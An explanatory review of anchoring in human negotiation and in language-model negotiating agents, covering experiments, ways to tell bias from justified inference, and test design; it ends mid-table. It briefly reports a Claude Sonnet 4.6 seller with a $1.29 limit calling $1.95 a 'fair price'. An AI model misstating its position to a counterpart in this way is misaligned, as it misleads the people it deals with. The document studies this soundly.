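# How language-model negotiators respond to anchoring and extreme opening offers

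## Background: opening offers and the anchoring effect in people

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates and offers to end up close to a number that came first. In a negotiation, that number is usually the opening offer, the first price or set of terms that either side proposes. Psychologists and economists have studied how much the opening offer affects the final price since the late 1960s. People now also let language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) bargain for them, and the earlier research on people supplies the terms and basic experimental designs for studying them.

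### One sale and its vocabulary

Suppose the buyer of a used bicycle will pay at most 100 and the seller will accept no less than 60. These limits are their reservation prices. The range between them, 40 wide, is the bargaining zone, and any price inside it leaves both people better off than no sale. Each person's surplus is the difference between the sale price and their own reservation price, so at a price of 85 the seller's surplus is 25 and the buyer's is 15. The two surpluses always add up to 40, so raising the price by one unit moves one unit of surplus from the buyer to the seller. If the talks end in an impasse, with no deal, both get nothing.

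Each side normally knows only its own limit. Each also has a target price, the price it hopes for, which for this seller might be 90. The buyer has to guess how low the seller would go, and the opening offer is often the first number she can use. Suppose the seller opens at 120, a price at which nobody expects a sale. The higher opening has influenced the buyer if she counters at 80 when she would have countered at 70 after an opening of 100. She might have a good reason to counter higher, since a high opening can be a sign that the seller has another customer waiting. Or she may have done so only because she had heard a higher number.

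An anchor is a number seen early that pulls later estimates or offers towards it. An arbitrary anchor, such as a random number, carries no information about the value being estimated or negotiated.

### The anchoring effect

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the best-known demonstration of anchoring, which used arbitrary anchors. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked for their own estimate. They had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65, according to *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (Orr and Guthrie, 2006). The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. That 20-point difference is a bit over a third of the 55-point difference between the anchors.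 Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Anchors also affect experts. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and students tour a real house and appraise it, and they varied the list price that participants saw. Both groups gave higher valuations when the list price was higher. For one house, agents who saw a list price of $65,900 valued it at $67,811 on average, and agents who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The difference between their valuations was about 41% of the difference between the list prices, a ratio called the anchoring index. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later experiment with agents and students, reports an index of 67% for the agents. Orr and Guthrie describe a study that found a similar effect in auditors. One group considered whether management fraud occurred in more than 10 of every 1,000 companies,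 and another considered whether it occurred in more than 200. The first group's average estimate was 16.5 per 1,000 and the second group's was 43.1.

Unlike the number on the wheel, a list price usually reflects something about what a house is worth, which matters a great deal for bargaining. Orr and Guthrie consider it reasonable for a buyer to rely on the list price. People go wrong when they rely on it too heavily, or when they rely on an irrelevant number, such as the median house price in Honolulu when the house is in Des Moines. When an appraiser's estimate moves with the list price, part of the shift may be reasonable and part excessive, and the appraisals alone are not enough to tell how much is which.

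Pooled evidence suggests that the distinction is real. The largest meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effects and reports an average difference between high and low anchors of g = 0.825. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual results within the groups (the pooled standard deviation), with a small correction for small samples. If bicycle prices typically vary by 5 around their average, a g of 1 means that one group's average price is 5 higher than the other's. The anchoring effect stays large after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, but it is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number or when participants have money at stake. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in economics*, pooled 53 studies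 of what people would pay for a good or accept for it, and found a moderate effect, weaker than the early studies had reported. So the wheel result is not a reliable guide to how strongly a random number will influence people spending their own money.

### Why a number pulls

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to adjustment that stops too early. In their account, people start from the anchor, move in the direction that seems right, and stop at the first value they find plausible, so their estimates stay too close to the anchor. The anchor can also come from a person's own partial calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave others the same product in ascending order. The students had time for only the first few multiplications and had to extrapolate from there. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending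 order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320.

On this account, the bicycle buyer starts at 120 and works down until a price seems defensible. The account doesn't explain why people stop where they do. If the reason were laziness, paying them for accuracy should weaken the anchor's effect, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

Under the rival account, selective accessibility, the buyer judges whether the bicycle could be worth 120 by looking for facts that would support that price, such as its new tyres and good brand. She rejects 120, but those facts now come to mind more easily when she works out her own figure. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler tested this against the simpler idea that any number people have in mind influences their next answer. They asked people whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin was taller or shorter than 150 metres, then asked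 some to estimate its height and others its width. As Orr and Guthrie report, the anchor moved the height estimates much more than the width estimates. Since both groups were given the same number, the anchor must have worked partly through what people had been thinking about the gate's height.

Another possible explanation, a more innocent one, is that people take the number as a hint from someone who knows. This cannot explain anchoring on a number from a spun wheel. It also fits haggling poorly, because a buyer has good reason to distrust a seller's hints.

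### What ambitious openings do

Bargaining experiments also reveal drawbacks that estimation tasks cannot show. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. In the table below, a positive g is good for the party who opened, or who opened more ambitiously, and a negative g is bad for them.

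| Outcome | Effects (studies) | g | Estimates corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, moving first against moving second | 80 (28) | 0.42 | −0.13 to 0.32 |
| Price, ambitious against moderate opening | 187 (38) | 1.14 | 0.32 and 0.56 |
| Reaching a deal at all | 13 (7) | −0.42 | no bias found |
| Recipient's satisfaction | 41 (15) | −0.40 | −0.34 |

The g of 1.14 supports the usual advice to open aggressively, but publication bias may have inflated it. Four of the seven checks for this bias found signs of it, and the two of those four that give a corrected estimate both cut the figure by half or more. The effect also depends on how far apart the experimenters set the two openings. Each extra one per cent of difference adds about 0.045 to g, so openings of $1,100 and $1,000 should produce a g of about 0.45. Two studies with different gaps can therefore report very different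 g values even if their negotiators are equally susceptible to anchoring. Results also vary widely between studies, and 80% of true effects should fall between −0.12 and 2.40.

The price measure also leaves out negotiations that end without a deal. A seller who opened at 150 and failed to sell the bicycle drops out of the average. Suppose a moderate opening always yields a sale at 80, while an ambitious one yields 85 when the bicycle sells. The seller's surplus from a sale rises from 20 to 25, so the ambitious opening pays only if at least four in five negotiations still close. There is much less evidence on lost deals than on price. It comes from seven studies, all of bargaining over a single issue.

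Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with 2,121 American participants in the role of buyer. In one, buyers negotiated only the price of a pharmaceutical plant, a scenario that Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler had used in 2001. In the other, they negotiated the purchase of a café, with several issues to trade off. Buyers of the plant had a limit of $25 million and received an opening offer of $21, $26, $31 or $36 million, so three of the four openings were above their limit. They predicted how likely an impasse was, rated the relationship with the seller, and then made up to four counteroffers to a seller who refused everything below the opening price. In both experiments, higher openings drew higher counteroffers, but they also made buyers think an impasse was more likely and rate the relationship worse. The effects on counteroffers were smaller in the café sale.

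The paper's summary attributes the counteroffers to selective accessibility, and the impasses and ill feeling to anger. The anger finding holds up reasonably well, although the main measure was whether buyers predicted an impasse, not whether they reached one. The claim about selective accessibility is much weaker. Buyers who said the offer made them think of the plant's advantages did counter higher, but higher openings made buyers report *fewer* such thoughts, the reverse of what the theory requires. The same reversal appeared for insufficient adjustment. Of the three mechanisms that should have helped the seller, only the impression that the seller was powerful worked in the predicted direction. The researchers suggest that anger crowded out favorable thoughts about the plant. People may also be unable to observe their own anchoring well enough to report it in a questionnaire, although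 Petrowsky and colleagues point out that this should produce no relationship rather than a reversed one.

### A number from an adversary

If an opening offer makes the seller look powerful, a buyer who raises her counteroffer may be drawing a conclusion from it rather than showing a bias. Almost none of the negotiation studies can distinguish inference from bias. The economists de Haan and Linde designed an experiment to do so in *Adversarial anchoring in bargaining* (2022).

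A producer names a take-it-or-leave-it price for a good, and a retailer accepts or refuses. The producer's cost is a random number between 200 and 600 that only she knows. The retailer can resell the good at a price between 600 and 1,100, which she does not know. He shares his profit equally with a second, passive retailer. Before naming her price, the producer must say whether it will be above or below a number Z. Five versions of the game differ only in where Z comes from:

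- there is no Z
- Z is a random draw
- the passive retailer picks Z before he knows the resale price
- the passive retailer picks Z knowing the resale price
- the retailer she is bargaining with picks Z, also knowing the resale price

Both retailers want a low price, so in the last three versions Z comes from someone with a motive to mislead her.

A producer who maximizes expected profit should ignore Z when it is random. If her cost is *c* and she asks a price *p* of at least 600, the chance that the resale price covers it is (1,100 − *p*)/500. Her expected profit is (*p* − *c*)(1,100 − *p*)/500, which is highest at *p* = 550 + *c*/2, whatever the value of Z. Yet each extra point on the random number raised the price that actual producers asked by about 0.22 points. The increase was about 0.31 points when the number came from the bargaining counterpart and about 0.43 when it came from the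 uninformed passive retailer, with no significant difference between the sources. The retailers' numbers contained no detectable information about the resale price. De Haan and Linde conclude that anchoring occurs even when the number comes from someone whose interests openly conflict with the producer's, and that their data give no evidence that producers were inferring information from the numbers.

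The first half of that conclusion is better supported. With about 30 producers in each version, the experiment could detect the effect of a number but would have missed a difference between sources smaller than roughly 0.28, which is more than the whole effect of the random draw. Some inference could therefore have gone undetected.

The producers who moved most with Z also tended to be the ones most influenced by random numbers in three general-knowledge questions afterwards. Three answers per person are weak evidence that a short quiz could predict bargaining behaviour. Using more than 50,000 anchored estimates, Röseler, Weber and colleagues conclude that measures of people's susceptibility to anchoring are unreliable (*Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*).

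The profits don't clearly support the advice to open aggressively. Retailers who could choose the number earned 39 points on average, against 35 for retailers in the version without one, a difference well within chance. Producers asked slightly more on average after hearing from the retailer (772 against 749), which is worse for the retailer, though this too could be chance. De Haan and Linde infer that the retailers did not know how to use their opportunity, and that the advice is therefore both valid and needed. They may be right, but Z also avoided the drawbacks that Petrowsky and colleagues measured, because a producer who took offence could not walk out. And a negotiator who knows less than the other side can lose money by opening too modestly, like a seller who asks 75 for the bicycle and never learns that the buyer would have paid 100. *When your anchor sinks your boat* argues that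 moving second can be better in price bargaining when one side knows much more than the other.

### When software does the bargaining

Unlike a person buying for herself, a software agent that counters at 80 instead of 70 loses the money of its principal, the person or organisation it negotiates for. The principal may see only the final price, and 85 looks like a success against a limit of 100. A firm that makes 10,000 such purchases through the same agent, paying 85 each time when 80 was available, loses 50,000. A seller who discovers the weakness can use the same opening offer every time.

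The evidence from people is a reason to look for anchoring in language models, but we cannot use it to predict the size of the effect. Ambitious opening offers affect people partly by angering them and partly by making the opponent seem powerful, and a model's reply to an outrageous price need not depend on either. A strong response to the opening offer also would not prove that the model is at fault, because a real seller's first price, unlike the spin of a wheel, can reveal something about what the seller will accept.

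## Deciding what counts as being anchored

A seller's first price can reveal something about her limit or about the item, so anyone testing for anchoring first has to decide how far a counteroffer *should* move in response.

### What an opening may change

An opening offer should not change the principal's limit. If a firm can buy the same part elsewhere for 100, this seller's opening of 150 does not change the other supplier's price. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) enforces the limit in its bargaining game by giving a buyer who exceeds it a utility of minus infinity. An agent that raises its limit from 100 to 105 because the seller opened high has made an error, whether or not it is reasonable to infer something from the opening offer.

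The agent doesn't know the seller's limit, so it has to estimate it. The seller's opening offer can be evidence of that limit, but also of other things. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the simulated opponent's prices depend on its limit, its degree of urgency and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), all of which are hidden.

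An opening offer may also change the agent's estimate of what the item is worth, if both sides are unsure of its value. Someone selling a car she has driven for years may base her asking price on what she knows about the engine. The buyer can then rightly change even its limit, provided the principal's instruction was "don't pay more than it's worth" and not "don't pay more than 9,000". A test prompt should make clear which instruction applies. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) explains the limit with a bag of rice that the buyer could get on the open market for $2.00, so the seller's offer reveals nothing about what the rice is worth.

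### The case for bias

The best evidence of bias comes from numbers that carry no information, such as the random draws that influenced producers' prices in the experiment by de Haan and Linde. Sellers have a motive to exaggerate their opening prices. If people can't ignore a random draw, they seem unlikely to discount a seller's opening price by the right amount.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports similar evidence for language models. Its agents negotiated a price along with other terms, such as annual service, and differed in how much weight they put on price. The final price was only weakly related to those weights and strongly related to the first price that either side proposed. This doesn't seem to be because the agents knew too little about each other. Those with a list of their partner's preferences scored above roughly 0.7 on belief accuracy by the middle of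 the talks, and even those without the list did better than chance. They apparently had the information to look for good trade-offs, but made small adjustments from the first number instead.

### The case for inference

Economists reply that openings often do carry information. A seller with high costs has little to lose if the talks fail, so she can risk opening high. De Haan and Linde make the same argument for buyers. A buyer who values the good highly loses more if the talks fail, so she has a reason to open generously. An aggressive opening can also mean that the other side has good alternatives or is stubborn, and a conciliatory reply may then be wise. In all these cases, a sensible negotiator moves towards the opening and looks anchored.

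The best field evidence comes from *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019), which used millions of online negotiations to study round-number prices. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower than other items did, but were 15–25% more likely to sell. Earlier researchers had attributed the lower offers to behavioural bias and advised sellers to avoid round numbers, according to NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* (2020). Backus and colleagues argue instead that sellers use round prices to signal that they will take less in return for a better chance of a sale, and that buyers who bid low have understood the signal correctly. The finding concerns how round a price is, so it doesn't show that a high opening reveals a high limit. It does show that a pattern can be mistaken for a bias if no one checks what the sellers were doing.

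Openings from language models can be informative as well. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the strongest being GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, bargained over an order quantity and a payment. The buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. Given the game's costs and prices, the most profitable order for the pair was the average demand. Buyers who opened asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, and the correlation between opening and final quantity was 0.911. A seller who went along with the buyer's number was therefore mostly responding to accurate information about demand, though someone who saw only the openings and final quantities might diagnose severe anchoring.

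When sellers opened, they proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two demand levels. The buyer already knew the demand, so the offer gave her no information about it. The same influence of the opening offer on the final quantity would therefore be reasonable when buyers opened but suspicious when sellers did.

Some researchers would say that anchoring can be both a bias and an inference. *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes* (2024) models the anchor as a prior, a starting belief that later evidence revises, and makes the prior strong enough to keep the conclusion near the anchor. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) summarizes work by Lieder and Griffiths, in which people adjust less when time is more valuable and more when errors are more serious. On their account, stopping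 early can be a sensible use of limited thinking time.

It is more useful to judge an agent by how much information the opening offer contained than by these theories of how the pull arises. The theories may well be right, but a principal who overpays by 10 has lost 10 under any of them. An agent should give a random number no weight, even if giving it some weight was an efficient way to think.

### A worked example

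Suppose a seller's cost is equally likely to be 30 or 50, and the seller opens at either 60 or 80. A low-cost seller opens at 80 half the time, and a high-cost seller does so four times out of five. The buyer knows these odds but not the cost, so before hearing an offer, the buyer's best estimate of the cost is 40.

In a group of 100 such sellers, 50 of each kind, 25 of the low-cost sellers and 40 of the high-cost sellers open at 80. High-cost sellers therefore make 40 of the 65 openings at 80, and the expected cost after such an opening is 30 + 20 × 40/65 = 42.3. The other 35 sellers open at 60, and only 10 of them have the high cost, so the expected cost after an opening of 60 is 30 + 20 × 10/35 = 35.7. These counts apply Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising odds in the light of evidence.

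Three quantities follow:

- **Response slope** = (counteroffer after the high opening − counteroffer after the low opening) / (high opening − low opening)
- **Justified slope** = the same ratio for an agent that draws only the inferences the opening supports
- **Susceptibility** = response slope − justified slope

Suppose a buyer with correct beliefs counters at the expected cost. When the openings differ by 20, her counteroffers differ by 6.6, so the justified slope is 0.33. If another buyer's counteroffers differ by 12, her response slope is 0.60 and her susceptibility is the difference between the two slopes, 0.27. Of that 12, 6.6 is inference from the opening, and the opening doesn't justify the other 5.4. A buyer who counters at 40 whatever the opening has a susceptibility of −0.33. She is also making a mistake, because she is ignoring useful evidence.

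If a computer draws the opening offers at random, a low-cost seller is as likely to open at 80 as a high-cost one. The expected cost therefore stays at 40 and the justified slope is zero, so the second buyer's entire slope of 0.60 is susceptibility. The 0.22 that de Haan and Linde measured with random numbers is also susceptibility, for the same reason.

However, the buyer has to know that the opening was drawn at random. A language model may have learned from its training text that sellers with high costs tend to open high. If nobody tells it that the openings in a test are random, it may infer from a high opening that the seller has high costs, which is reasonable in general but wrong in this case. De Haan and Linde told their participants where the number came from. Someone testing models should do the same, or work out the justified slope from what the model could have known.

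The justified slope can also change once sellers learn how the buyer behaves. In the example, a low-cost seller who opens at 60 receives a counteroffer 6.6 lower than if she had opened at 80, so she has a reason to open at 80 instead. If low-cost sellers start opening at 80 seven times in ten, the justified slope drops to 0.13. At eight times in ten it is zero, because both kinds of seller then behave identically. An agent that keeps its old slope of 0.33 is now susceptible, even though its own behavior hasn't changed. This matters more for software than for a person buying one house, because an agent that handles thousands of purchases gives sellers many chances to learn.

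A signal survives only if sending it puts those who would fake it at a disadvantage. Round prices on the online marketplace meet this condition because they attract lower offers, which a seller holding out for the top price doesn't want. The obvious drawback of a high opening is the risk of an impasse. That risk matters more to a low-cost seller, who has more surplus to lose, so high openings may stay somewhat informative. How informative they are has to be measured and will vary between markets.

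### Why the counteroffer rule matters

Countering at expected cost keeps the arithmetic simple, but a buyer with the same beliefs who wants to maximize her profit might make a different counteroffer. Suppose her counteroffer is final and the seller accepts any price that covers her cost. The only sensible offers are then 30, which only a low-cost seller accepts, and 50, which both types accept.

If the item is worth 90 to the buyer, she should offer 50 after an opening of 80. That guarantees her a profit of 40, while an offer of 30 gives her a 38% chance of a profit of 60, or 23 on average. After an opening of 60, she should offer 30, because the chance that the seller has the low cost is 71% and the offer earns 43 on average. Her offers differ by 20, as do the openings, so the justified slope is 1. If the item is worth 120 to her, she should offer 50 after either opening, so the justified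 slope is zero.

Two buyers with the same correct beliefs can have justified slopes of 0 and 1, so a tester who looks only at counteroffers has to specify the agent's payoffs and the rules of the game before calling any slope excessive. Asking the agent to estimate the seller's limit also helps. Zhang and colleagues, for example, can compare an agent's stated beliefs with exact Bayesian ones because they wrote their simulated opponent's rules.

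Another option is to limit what the opening can reveal. In the rice scenario that Miceli-Barone and colleagues use, the seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10. The buyer knows this, so nothing the seller asks or claims can justify believing that the limit is outside that range. In one of their dialogues, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, a seller with a limit of $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. In other versions the buyer knows the seller's exact limit, so she can't learn anything about it from the opening, although she could still learn how stubborn the seller is.

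### When the price follows the opening and no estimate moves

A third explanation for a final price that tracks the opening is that both sides concede by a fixed rule, which requires neither bias nor inference. If the buyer always opens at 40 and each side gives up 10 per round until they meet, the final price is the midpoint of the two openings, so it rises when the seller opens higher.

| Round | Seller (opened at 80) | Buyer | Seller (opened at 100) | Buyer |
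|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 70 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 (deal) | 80 | 60 |
| 4 | | | 70 | 70 (deal) |

The higher opening raises the final price from 60 to 70, an increase equal to half the change in the opening, but nobody's valuation changes. The buyer makes the same offers in both negotiations until the shorter one ends, so her response slope is zero in every round the two share. She pays more only because she keeps conceding for longer.

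This weakens the evidence in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Agents that simply matched each other's concessions would also produce final prices that follow the first price and barely depend on how much each agent cares about price. Models show some sign of drifting towards the middle. Liang and Xu's buyers got 40% of the surplus in one setting where theory predicted about 13%, and 71% where it predicted about 91%. Equal concessions could produce these results, but so could a preference for fair splits.

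The principal loses 10 either way, so equal concessions are still a weakness. This buyer needs a better rule for when to stop conceding. Telling her to ignore the seller's opening would achieve nothing, because her offers don't depend on it anyway.

### Separating toughness from resistance

An agent can get low prices because openings don't sway it or because it bids low against everyone. To separate the two, write the counteroffer as a level plus a slope times the opening. It is convenient to measure the opening from some middling value, here 70, since otherwise the level would be the reply to an opening of zero:

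counteroffer = level + response slope × (opening − 70)

and, since the response slope has two parts,

counteroffer = level + (justified slope + susceptibility) × (opening − 70)

The level measures toughness, meaning how much an agent demands and how little it concedes on average. For a buyer, a lower level is tougher. Resistance means low susceptibility, so a resistant agent has a small excess slope. The buyer with correct beliefs counters at 35.7 and 42.3, giving a level of 39 and a slope of 0.33. A buyer who counters at 33 and 45 is equally tough, because the level is also 39, but is not resistant, because the slope is 0.60.

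If the second buyer lowered each of her counteroffers by 10, to 23 and 35, she would probably pay less than the buyer with correct beliefs, provided her deals still closed. Yet a seller who opened at 80 instead of 60 would still get 12 more from her, and her susceptibility would still be 0.27. Similarly, a defence that improves an agent's average price may only have made the agent bargain harder, without making it less susceptible to anchoring. An agent that makes generous counteroffers can also be perfectly resistant to anchoring.

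Miceli-Barone and colleagues show how toughness can change without any opening to respond to. In their game both sides name a price at the same moment, so neither side's first offer can be a reaction to the other's. Agents that knew the other side's limit opened more softly and conceded more than agents that didn't. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, the buyer took 52% of the surplus when both sides knew both limits, and 70% when only the seller did. Theory predicts that the better-informed side should do well, but here it did badly. The pattern held for all five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A measure of how agents respond to openings would not have detected the informed agents' softness.

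Firmness is broader than resistance because it means holding to the principal's limits and interests under any kind of pressure. A low susceptibility score is only part of the evidence for it, since an agent with no excess slope may still give way when a seller pleads or bullies. Conversely, an agent with a slope of 0.60 may never exceed its limit.

### Where the straight line fails

The level-and-slope model works best for openings that a real seller might make. Suppose the seller in the worked example opens at 500. If both kinds of seller are equally likely to open that high, the opening contains no information about cost, and the buyer's estimate should go back to 40, below the 42.3 that an opening of 80 justifies. So as the opening increases, the justified estimate rises and then falls.

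Absurd openings can also make a susceptible agent look resistant. Suppose an agent counters at 42.3 after an opening of 80 and at 60 after an opening of 500. Its response slope is only 0.04 because the openings are 420 apart, but its second counteroffer is 20 higher than it should be. Testers who include extreme openings should also use several openings between moderate and absurd, and report the excess in money as well as the slope.

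A seller's threat to walk away also makes anchoring harder to identify. If she says that another buyer is coming at five o'clock, a low counteroffer becomes riskier, and a higher one may be justified even though the buyer's estimate of her cost hasn't changed. How much higher depends on how credible the threat is. A test that raises the asking price and adds a threat at the same time can't separate their effects.

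The agent can also walk away, which leaves no counteroffer to measure. For example, an agent might bid low in half of its runs and high in the other half, whatever the opening, except that it quits instead of bidding low when the seller opens at 100. The average of the remaining counteroffers would then be higher after that opening, even though the opening did not raise any individual bid. Reporting how often the agent quits after each opening would expose this.

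Finally, one slope may not describe a whole negotiation. In the pharmaceutical-plant experiment by Petrowsky and colleagues, each $5 million increase in the opening offer raised buyers' first counteroffer by 0.32 standard deviations and their last by 0.50. In the café sale, the figures were 0.22 and 0.38. Since the standard deviation can differ between rounds, these figures don't show how much the effect grew in dollars. The growth also isn't necessarily bias, because buyers who reached their fourth counteroffer had already been refused three times, and each refusal is itself evidence about the seller's limit. The justified slope can therefore also rise during the talks, so a tester has to calculate it separately for each round.

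## Testing whether an arbitrary number shifts a model's valuation

The simplest test uses a number that the model is told is random, so the justified slope is zero and any response to the number is susceptibility. The tester writes that a random-number generator has produced 37, describes an item and asks the model what the item is worth. In a separate session, the tester gives the same prompt with 82 in place of 37. If the valuations average 60 with 37 and 69 with 82, the response slope is (69 − 60)/(82 − 37) = 0.20.

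The tester can ask for an estimate of the market price, the most the model would pay (its willingness to pay) or a reservation price. If the principal has already set a limit of 100, the model should answer 100 whatever number the generator produced, and a single wrong answer reveals a fault. Measuring the slope of the model's answers against the generated numbers makes more sense when the model has to work out the valuation itself.

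### Arbitrary prices and people

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, reports the best-known version of this test on people. They showed business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of the answers led to real purchases. Students with digits in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. The two groups' digits differed by about 80, so the response slope was roughly 0.5.

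Nearly all the students still valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball. A model could also rank products sensibly while an arbitrary number inflates all its prices, so a sensible ranking is not evidence that the model resists anchoring.

Later experiments found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) tested arbitrary prices on common goods and lotteries and found weak effects at best. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated a companion experiment, in which people named their price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found no statistically significant effect. A slope of 0.5 is therefore a poor benchmark for how people behave.

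### Choices in the design

Each question needs a new session. Otherwise the first number stays in the prompt along with the model's first answer, which can also act as an anchor. Each prompt also needs many runs, because a model's output is usually partly random and the same prompt can produce different prices.

Running each item more times can't make up for having few items. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of seven models, tested an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell slightly on all five items, but with so few items the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

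A neutral control shows whether the sentence containing the number has an effect even without the number. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) replaced the number on a slot machine with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens (the units of text a model processes). The two prompts differed only in whether they contained a number.

Test items must also have answers the model hasn't memorised. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-120B well-known general-knowledge questions, and its median anchoring index was exactly zero. On invented quantities the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model essentially repeated the anchor. A tester who used only the familiar questions would have concluded that the model was immune to anchoring. Invented quantities can exaggerate the effect, because a model with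 no other information may reasonably treat the only number in the prompt as a hint unless the prompt clearly says it is random. A made-up product with a detailed description is a good compromise, because the model cannot have seen its price but can estimate it from costs and competitors' prices.

The same number can also be tested with and without a reason to trust it. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, set high anchors at 1.5 times the true answer and low anchors at the true answer divided by 1.5, for 50 factual questions. One version of the prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator and another to a reliable reference source. The measure is an anchoring index on a logarithmic scale:

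index = (ln high estimate − ln low estimate) / (ln high anchor − ln low anchor)

If the true answer is 100, the anchors are 150 and 66.7. Estimates of 110 and 95 then give an index of 0.18. Subtracting the index for random numbers from the index for reliable ones shows how much more the reliable numbers shift the model's estimates. A difference of zero is ambiguous, because neither source should shift the estimate if the model can already produce the right answer. Jhang's design covers recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

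*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) counts 2,430 ways to run one anchoring test, by combining nine models with different system prompts, anchor distances, ways of presenting the number, questions and outlier rules. With this many choices, a tester could keep trying designs until one gave the desired answer, so testers should settle these choices before they see any results.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

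Early work on models mostly used numbers that could be informative. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and found that anchoring persisted in the stronger models. Their anchors were facts and expert opinions, so the models may have been partly right to move towards them. Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) did not remove the effect, and neither did telling them to ignore the anchor.

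Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on the 100 SynAnchors questions, with 100 runs per condition. For 60 of the questions, they first asked the model whether the answer was higher or lower than some figure, without indicating that the figure was arbitrary. For the other 40, they mentioned in the prompt where a slot machine had stopped, which is a much better test of arbitrary anchors.

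| Model | Anchoring index, higher-or-lower questions | Slot-machine questions counted as anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.475 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking mode) | 0.321 | 5.0% |

The larger models did better, especially on the slot-machine questions. But the slot-machine measure averages the absolute difference between answers with and without the number, so it also counts movement away from the number, and random variation inflates it. A model that answers 90 or 110 at random, whatever the prompt, would score an average error of about 10% without any anchoring. Huang and colleagues also require a statistically significant shift, which screens out pure noise, but a noisy model with a tiny shift can still pass.

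*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) used spinners and wheels to test six small, old models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. Moving the number from 10 to 65 raised the typical model's estimate by 7.17 percentage points, or about 0.13 points for each unit increase in the number. Owusu and colleagues found that the effect varies a lot even between models of similar size. They gave each model nine possible answers, ranging from the low anchor to the high one. The low slot-machine number moved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average answer down by 14% of that range, and the high number moved it up by 20%. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 6% and 2%.

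In August 2026, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* reported that earlier scores compromise the independence of models used as judges. An earlier score can be evidence of quality, so it is not an arbitrary number.

It is unclear whether reasoning helps. Huang and colleagues credit it for the good results of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, but these models differ from the others in many other ways. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested this more directly by varying how much the models reasoned, and found that extra reasoning didn't reduce anchoring at all. That result also rests on few items, but it is a reason not to assume that a model with a larger reasoning budget will be less susceptible.

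### A suggested price and the authority behind it

The most detailed pricing experiment is Cohen and Hage-Youssef's *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (July 2026), which collected more than 350,000 recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, two of their makers' smaller models. The paper is a publication of CRA, a consultancy. CRA's *Confirmation bias in LLM pricing recommendations* (2026) credits it to "CRA's Maxime Cohen" and a co-author, but the paper itself lists both at McGill University.

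Each model played a pricing strategist and recommended a launch price for a premium T-shirt that cost $12 to make. Without a suggested price, Claude's median recommendation was $65 and GPT's was $58. Cohen and Hage-Youssef then added a sentence in which someone, such as an intern, a manager or the consulting firm McKinsey, suggested a price. These prices are not arbitrary, because a colleague's suggestion may reflect real knowledge. Some shift toward the suggestion is probably justified, but how much is unknown, so the slopes below, which are calculated from the average shifts, do not measure susceptibility.

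| Suggested prices compared | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
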